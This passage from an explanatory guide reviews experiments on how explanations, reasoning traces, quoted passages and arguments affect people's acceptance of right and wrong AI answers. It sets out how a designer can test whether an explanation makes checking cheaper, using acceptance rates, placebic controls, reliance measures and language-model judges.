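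The improvement in overall accuracy was significant in the researchers' statistical model (*p* = 0.032), but their interval for the raw difference between the two groups runs from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 17. People also accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided argument than with arguments on both sides (58.0 against 46.9 per cent, *p* = 0.017 in the same model). These were the only two significant results among 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither would remain significant under a strict correction for 12 tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.004.

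It is still plausible that two-sided arguments work better than one-sided ones, because Si and colleagues found the same advantage with different people and a different task. But people shown both arguments also accepted fewer right answers than people shown only the supporting one (67.7 against 74.0 per cent).

An example from the experiment shows why arguments against an answer may have a limited effect. The argument against a correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that somebody could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but did not show that anyone had made them. This kind of argument can be written against almost any answer. For the officer, "the figures might measure different things" would be a reason to check the definitions, but she would have to read them to find out whether the figures do measure different things.

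### Do reasoning traces increase overreliance?

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace, but about the same share of wrong ones. They accepted 75.0 per cent of right answers with a trace and 60.4 per cent with the answer alone. For wrong answers, the figures were 54.0 and 54.2 per cent. These results don't support the paper's stronger claim that traces increase people's acceptance of answers regardless of whether the answers are correct.

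The researchers report no statistical test between these two groups because they compared every condition with the two-sided arguments. A rough calculation that treats each judgement as independent puts the increase for right answers between about 2 and 28 percentage points. For wrong answers, the change could range from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. Both ranges should be wider because each person judged eight answers. The experiment therefore gives no sign that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it does not rule this out.

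"False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent. It was 43.9 per cent for one-sided arguments and 41.9 per cent for traces, although the researchers also write in the paper's introduction that both significantly increased it. Unlike overreliance, false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. People who saw traces seem to have accepted many more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, which would lower false trust without their catching more mistakes.

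One-sided arguments are a better example of persuasion. They raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8, although the second change could easily be due to chance. They were also the most popular form. Participants called them helpful for understanding the AI in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for traces. A designer who chose the explanation with the highest ratings would therefore have chosen the one with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

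Traces may have helped people more than their low ratings suggest. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 per cent of the time and judged 66.7 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 86.7 and 55.8 per cent when they found it helpful. A trace may be confused or hesitant because the problem is hard for the model, and readers may notice this even if they can't follow the mathematics. A summary could remove such signs, but people with summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people with full traces (51.0 per cent), so the experiment provides no evidence that summarising did harm.

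### The results side by side

The table gives the results of the three experiments from 2026. In the experiment with science articles, the shares of right and wrong answers accepted are estimates from the formula above. For fact-checking, a correct decision means using a right verdict or choosing to do more research on a wrong one.

| Task and error rate | Evidence shown | Correct decisions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per answer |
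|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science articles, 30% wrong | Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 46 s |
| | Three passages | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 33 s |
| | Written explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 25 s |
| Fact-checking, 50% wrong | Documents and certainty | 68.7% | 72.8% | 35.5% | – |
| | The same, with the verdict explained | 68.3% | 76.1% | 39.5% | – |
| | The same, with the certainty explained | 69.6% | 71.4% | 32.1% | – |
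| Exam problems, 50% wrong | Answer alone | 53.1% | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| | Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | – |
| | Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | – |
| | Summary of the trace | 57.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | – |
| | Full reasoning trace | 60.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | – |

The percentages for the exam problems come from the counts in the paper's appendix. They differ slightly from the paper's main results. For example, the figure for the answer alone is 53.8 per cent in the main results.

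Kinds of evidence can only be compared fairly within the same task. People made more correct decisions about science articles than about exam problems mainly because the articles were easier, so that difference doesn't show which evidence is better. The comparison between full reasoning traces and summaries also lacks times, which would be most interesting there because a full trace takes much longer to read and seems to have produced similar results.

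### Why the results differ

An explanation seems to do most harm when it replaces something the reader could have checked. In the experiment with science articles, the group given explanations lost access to a text that would have exposed most of the mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, explanations were added to documents that everyone kept. With exam problems, explanations replaced nothing useful, because people who saw only an answer had almost no basis for judging it. Explanations can therefore increase overreliance compared with a source, even if they don't compared with an unsupported answer.

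This also fits the results of Si and colleagues, who found that passages with an explanation helped no more than the passages alone. It suggests that the officer should see the quotations from pages 9 and 23, whether or not a written explanation appears beside them.

How easily people catch wrong answers may also depend on how those answers were produced. Irons and colleagues asked a model for plausible but wrong answers, then edited them to match the style of the right ones. Some of these answers replaced the facts completely, for example by naming drones with thermal cameras instead of camera traps on the ground. A passage about the camera traps exposes that mistake at once. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers to exam problems came from mistakes that the model itself made and failed to correct during a long calculation. An assistant that takes the right statistic from the wrong year makes this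 second kind of mistake, and the passage it quotes may look convincing. With passages, people might therefore catch fewer of a real assistant's mistakes than the 81 per cent they caught in the experiment.

The consequences of rejecting an answer also differed. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who distrusted a verdict could choose to do more research without actually having to do any. With exam problems, participants lost as much money for wrongly rejecting an answer as for wrongly accepting one. The officer has to read the report if she rejects an answer, so she may be more reluctant to reject one than the fact-checkers were.

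The AI's error rate can change which kind of evidence works best. The table shows what share of answers about science articles people would judge correctly at different error rates, if they kept accepting the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones.

| Error rate | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
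| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% |

Explanations would give the highest accuracy at any error rate below about 18 per cent, because accepting nearly every answer works well when nearly all of them are right. At an error rate of 10 per cent, however, accepting every answer without reading any evidence would give 90 per cent accuracy. Explanations would raise that by only two percentage points, and people would still accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers.

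The same calculation changes the ranking for exam problems. If only 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, people with traces would judge 72 per cent correctly, people with one-sided arguments 71 per cent, and people with arguments on both sides 66 per cent. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong favours evidence that makes people doubtful. A designer whose assistant is usually right should therefore look at the two acceptance rates separately rather than at overall accuracy.

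These projections assume that people would behave the same way at a different error rate. But they might become less careful if they rarely found a mistake, or more trusting of a source that had always agreed with the answer. None of the three experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how large these effects would be.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

All five experiments concern introspective and extrospective evidence, but the two are not always easy to tell apart. In the experiment with science articles, the written explanation was an argument produced after the answer, and readers could not check it against the article because they did not have it. If they had, the explanation would have been extrospective evidence.

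None of the experiments described so far has tested background evidence as an alternative to any of the other three kinds. Goyal and colleagues measured what background adds to extrospective evidence, but they didn't test whether adding a paragraph of background helps readers more than adding another passage from the source.

None of these experiments has compared global with extrospective evidence. Cau and Spano compared global with introspective evidence, but did not test an error rate. No experiment has given one group a warning such as "often wrong on totals" and another group the relevant page, then compared how many mistakes each caught and how long it took.

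The missing comparison matters because passages and warnings may fail differently. A reader given only passages might check every answer equally carefully, even though few need it. If she had only warnings, she might know exactly which answers to doubt but still have to search 40 pages to check each one.

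## Testing whether an explanation has made checking cheaper

A designer could make the missing comparison between passages and warnings by testing both on the officer's colleagues. The same procedure can show whether a single explanation saves people more time than it takes up.

### Setting up the test

The designer collects questions that officers have asked and the assistant's answers to them, and has someone work out which answers are right. The participants should be people who do this work, and all of them should be able to open the full report, as they could at their desks. The designer then randomly assigns the participants to four groups.

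| What participants get | What the group measures |
|---|---|
| The report | How fast and accurate people are without the assistant |
| The report and the answer | How they check an answer that has no explanation |
| The report, the answer and the explanation | What changes when they have the explanation |
| The report, the answer and an empty text of similar length | Whether the change comes from the explanation's content |

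The designer can measure how accurate the AI is on its own without recruiting participants, because they already know which answers are right. To claim complementary performance, the designer has to show that the third group scores higher than both the AI alone and the first group.

For each answer, the designer records how long the participant took, whether they accepted it and, if not, which figure they would use instead. The results should report the share of right answers accepted separately from the share of wrong answers accepted. Any payment should reflect the real consequences of mistakes. If using a wrong figure wastes 100 minutes and rejecting a right one wastes 60, participants could lose $1.00 for the first mistake and $0.60 for the second.

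The designer also has to choose the share of wrong answers, and a realistic share can make the test very large. Suppose the designer wants to detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 45 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, each group has to make about 170 decisions about wrong answers. That takes about 340 answers per group if half are wrong, and about 3,400 if 5 per cent are wrong. Both figures are based on the assumption that every decision is independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

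This is one reason researchers include so many wrong answers. Palod and colleagues, who made half of their answers wrong, give another reason. If a model is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well, so every kind of explanation appears to work.

### Two interfaces with the same accuracy

Suppose that people using interface A accept 95 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, while people using interface B accept 85 and 20 per cent. The share of answers they judge correctly is

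(1 − *q*) × (share of right answers accepted) + *q* × (share of wrong answers rejected),

where *q* is the error rate, as before.

| Error rate | Interface A | Interface B | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.25% | 84.75% | 95% |
| 20% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 50% |

In a test with 20 per cent of answers wrong, people would judge the same number of answers correctly with either interface, although they miss three times as many errors with A as with B. In a test with 50 per cent wrong, they would do much better with B. If the assistant were wrong only 5 per cent of the time in actual use, people would judge more answers correctly with A than with B, and they would do better still by accepting every answer. The designer can make these projections, like the earlier ones for science articles, only by recording the two acceptance rates separately.

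### Adding time and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and leaves out time. With the symbols from the checking rule, the average loss per answer is

*c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fR*.

This measure adds the time spent checking, the loss from accepting wrong answers and the loss from rejecting right ones. Suppose a check takes 1 minute with interface A and 3 minutes with B, and mistakes cause the losses given above. The table shows the average minutes lost per answer.

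| Error rate | Interface A | Interface B | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 14.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, B is slightly better than A despite its slower checks, because accepting a wrong answer wastes more time than rejecting a right one. B overtakes A at an error rate of about 17 per cent. If accepting a wrong figure wasted 1,000 minutes, B would overtake A at about 2 per cent.

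To find out whether an explanation has made checking easier, the designer compares this total with the total for the group that saw only the answer. A shorter checking time isn't enough evidence, because people also finish sooner when they stop checking. If officers with an explanation take a minute less and never open the report, the designer needs their acceptance rates to tell whether the explanation made reading the report unnecessary or only discouraged it.

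### Text that only looks like an explanation

An explanation may change people's decisions because of its content, or merely because there is more on the screen. The designer can tell these apart by comparing the results with those of the group shown the empty text, which researchers call "placebic".

Lai and Tan included a similar control in their 2018 experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. One group saw the machine's prediction with a random heatmap, which marked words as important regardless of the prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this group ranked above the group that saw only the prediction, in accuracy and in how often people accepted the predictions. Random marks could not help anybody recognise a fake review, so they probably raised accuracy by making people more willing to follow a machine that was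 better at the task than they were. The group with a genuine heatmap ranked higher still, and only that further gain is evidence that the heatmap's content helped.

For the officer's assistant, the empty text could be "The assistant located the relevant passages, compared the figures for the two years and calculated the percentage change." This would fit any answer of this type, right or wrong. If officers accept as many wrong answers with this text as with the real explanation, and more than with the answer alone, that is evidence that the real explanation persuades them without informing them.

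An empty version of a quotation is harder to find. A random passage from the report may make the officer suspicious, much as irrelevant background made people reject right answers in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. An explanation borrowed from another answer has the same problem, because its figures will not match. With controls like these, the designer should check whether people reject more right answers as well as whether they accept more wrong ones.

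### Grading reliance by outcome or by strategy

The measures so far are outcome-graded, so accepting a wrong answer counts as a mistake however reasonable it was at the time. Fok and Weld object that outcome grading depends on facts nobody has when making the decision. In their example, two loan applications are identical, and the AI advises that both borrowers are unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nothing distinguished them when the decision was made. Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

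Fok and Weld illustrate a further objection with Avery and Blake, who both recognise the 10 per cent of answers that the AI gets right. Avery scores 82 per cent and Blake 55 per cent, yet both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting a wrong answer counts as appropriate even when they then choose a different wrong one. Avery would do this about 18 times in 100 images, and Blake about 45 times.

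The example shows that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions, but it doesn't support grading by strategy. Avery and Blake follow the best strategy available to them, so grading by strategy would also rate them equally. Fok and Weld accept that a good strategy may not produce complementary performance, and recommend overall performance as the better objective.

Strategy grading is also harder to carry out, because the designer has to decide what the officer could have expected. Accepting a wrong answer about a single fact was reasonable if she knew only that the assistant was right about 95 per cent of such facts, but not if the quoted passage plainly contradicted the answer. To grade the many cases in between, the designer would need to know how often answers with similar quotations are wrong.

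### The case for measuring outcomes

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) defend a measure based on outcomes. Some of an AI's errors are systematic, so a person looking at each case may be able to recognise them. Researchers can see how well she does this only by comparing her decisions with the right answers.

Their measure requires participants to decide alone, see the AI's advice, and decide again. It consists of two ratios:

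- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's right answer, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person kept her right answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that in such cases the person may only be following her own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for recording the person's first decision. It matters whether bad advice led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have been wrong anyway.

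Researchers still use conflicting terms for these outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes three systems of labels. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct answer, the systems label this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent work, finds that all three are in common use. A designer should therefore publish the count of each outcome behind any reliance score.

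Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw highlights of the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without highlights and 38.9 per cent with them (*p* = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent without highlights and 69.5 per cent with them (*p* = 0.54).

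The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have reduced self-reliance significantly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the result for self-reliance is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The highlights could therefore have made people more compliant in both situations. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

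The measure also has a practical drawback in the officer's case, because participants would have to read the 40 pages to give a first answer, leaving little work for the explanation to save. The designer can avoid this by taking the unaided answers from a separate group. That shows how often people are right alone, but not which individuals changed their minds.

### Following the AI too often, or at the wrong times

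Even with two good acceptance rates, a designer cannot tell what to change. Guo and colleagues separate two reasons why people with AI advice do worse than they could. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when they disagree. Reliance loss comes from following it too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the officer and the assistant are both right on the same 70 of 100 questions. The assistant alone is right on another 15, the officer alone on another 10, and both give the same wrong answer to the last 5. Always following the assistant scores 85. Choosing correctly in all 25 disagreements scores 95, so there are 10 points to gain.

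If the officer follows the assistant in 15 of the 25 disagreements, her reliance level is exactly right. But if she picks those 15 at random, she will be right in only 13 disagreements on average and score 83. She loses 12 points, all through poor discrimination. A colleague who always follows the assistant loses 10 points, all through relying on it too much. The officer needs evidence about individual answers. Telling her how accurate the assistant is would not help, because she already follows it as often as she should.

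Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the machine was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between their answers and the machine's would have improved little on always following the machine. An experiment like that has almost no chance of showing complementary performance. A designer can check for this problem in a small pilot by counting the questions that people get right and the assistant gets wrong.

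Discrimination loss depends on what counts as the best possible score. No officer could score 95 if some of the disagreements gave her no clue about who was right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that treats every case as fully knowable, so some of the loss they measured may be unavoidable. They report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Ratings of trust and preference

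Asking people whether they trust an assistant is quicker than measuring what they do with its answers, but can give different results. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, while the share of right advice that people switched to rose by 9 percentage points. A designer who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the highlights made no difference. In the exam study, people accepted more wrong answers with the form of explanation they rated most helpful than with any other, so the ratings made that form look better than it was.

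Confidence ratings need careful interpretation too. Schemmer and colleagues write that confidence rose more with highlights, but their table lists the larger rise for the group without them. Whichever is correct, a rise in confidence is good only if people have also become more accurate. Once a designer knows that an interface helps people, ratings are still useful for finding out whether they will put up with it.

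### Error rates, expertise and practice

The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86 per cent accurate. The researchers chose reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. This gave them enough wrong predictions to study, but it also made keeping one's own opinion look like a better strategy than it would be on a normal sample of reviews. If participants who saw highlights had acted the same way on a normal sample, they would have judged roughly 67 per cent of reviews correctly. They would have scored 86 per cent by following every prediction.

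A designer can include extra wrong answers in the test and then recalculate the results for the true error rate, as with interfaces A and B. Adding a smaller group that sees wrong answers at the true rate is worthwhile, because people may check less carefully when they rarely find a mistake.

Relying on crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay online, is another source of error. Schemmer and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to professionals who screen reviews. The exam study by Palod and colleagues suggests how much knowledge could matter. Before each problem, participants said whether they could solve it. The table shows the share of the AI's answers that they judged correctly.

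| Could they solve the problem? | Answer alone | Arguments for and against | Full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Might, with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| No | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.9% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, while the others did worst without one. Few decisions fall in the top row, so the reversal may be due to chance. Those participants also had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them judge it. Still, a test on people who know nothing about water statistics could easily favour an explanation that hinders experts.

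These experiments also end before people have had much practice. Palod and colleagues planned sessions of about 20 minutes, but an officer might use the same assistant for years. With practice, she could learn where the company puts its definitions and check a quotation in half the time. She might also stop reading the quotations after fifty in a row had supported the answer. The designer can look for early signs of either change by comparing the first and last answers in a session, but should repeat the test with the same officers after some weeks of ordinary use.

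### Language models as judges

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as stand-ins. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran five such experiments in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with 2,730 judgements and no human participants. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use for 60 weeks, and SHAP measured how much each input had contributed to each forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned these measurements into written explanations. The same two models also acted as readers. In the comparisons below, the readers always saw the SHAP values, so the experiments tested what the prose added to the numbers.

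| Task for the judging models | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
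| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is clear. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the consumption figures for earlier weeks, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The explanations treated these figures as correct and described how they had led to the forecast. With the explanations, the judges caught half as many of the unreliable forecasts (*p* = 0.0003). A test that used only ordinary weeks would have missed this harm. The officer's designer should therefore include some abnormal cases, such as a report with a misprinted table.

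Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, but most of the comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. In the task about different inputs, for example, explanations could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct prediction by a fifth to more than doubling them. The first two rows of the table involve the same task and the same kinds of information, yet accuracy with explanations was 39.2 per cent in one and 47.9 per cent in the other, a larger gap than any difference the explanations made within either experiment.

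The control text was an explanation of a different week's forecast. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.90 with the control and 3.95 with the real explanation. The paper's abstract attributes the rise to the presence of text rather than its content. The rise was clear with the real explanation (*p* = 0.002) but borderline with the control (*p* = 0.051). The difference between the two texts was too uncertain to show that they had the same effect (*p* = 0.12). The control also had content of its own, since it was a full explanation with another week's figures.

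The main limit is that nobody knows whether people would respond the same way. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might mislead people even more than it misled the models, and they call for tests on people. They also cite evidence that model judges agree with people about broad qualities of an explanation but are less reliable at checking numbers, which these tasks required. Hong and Roth's earlier comparison is another reason for caution, because its explanations helped language models far more than they helped volunteers.

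Before the real test, a designer can still use model judges to pick out explanations that contradict the quoted figures or leave out a year, so that officers don't spend time on versions with obvious faults. But the designer has to measure the checking time and the two acceptance rates with the people who will use the assistant.
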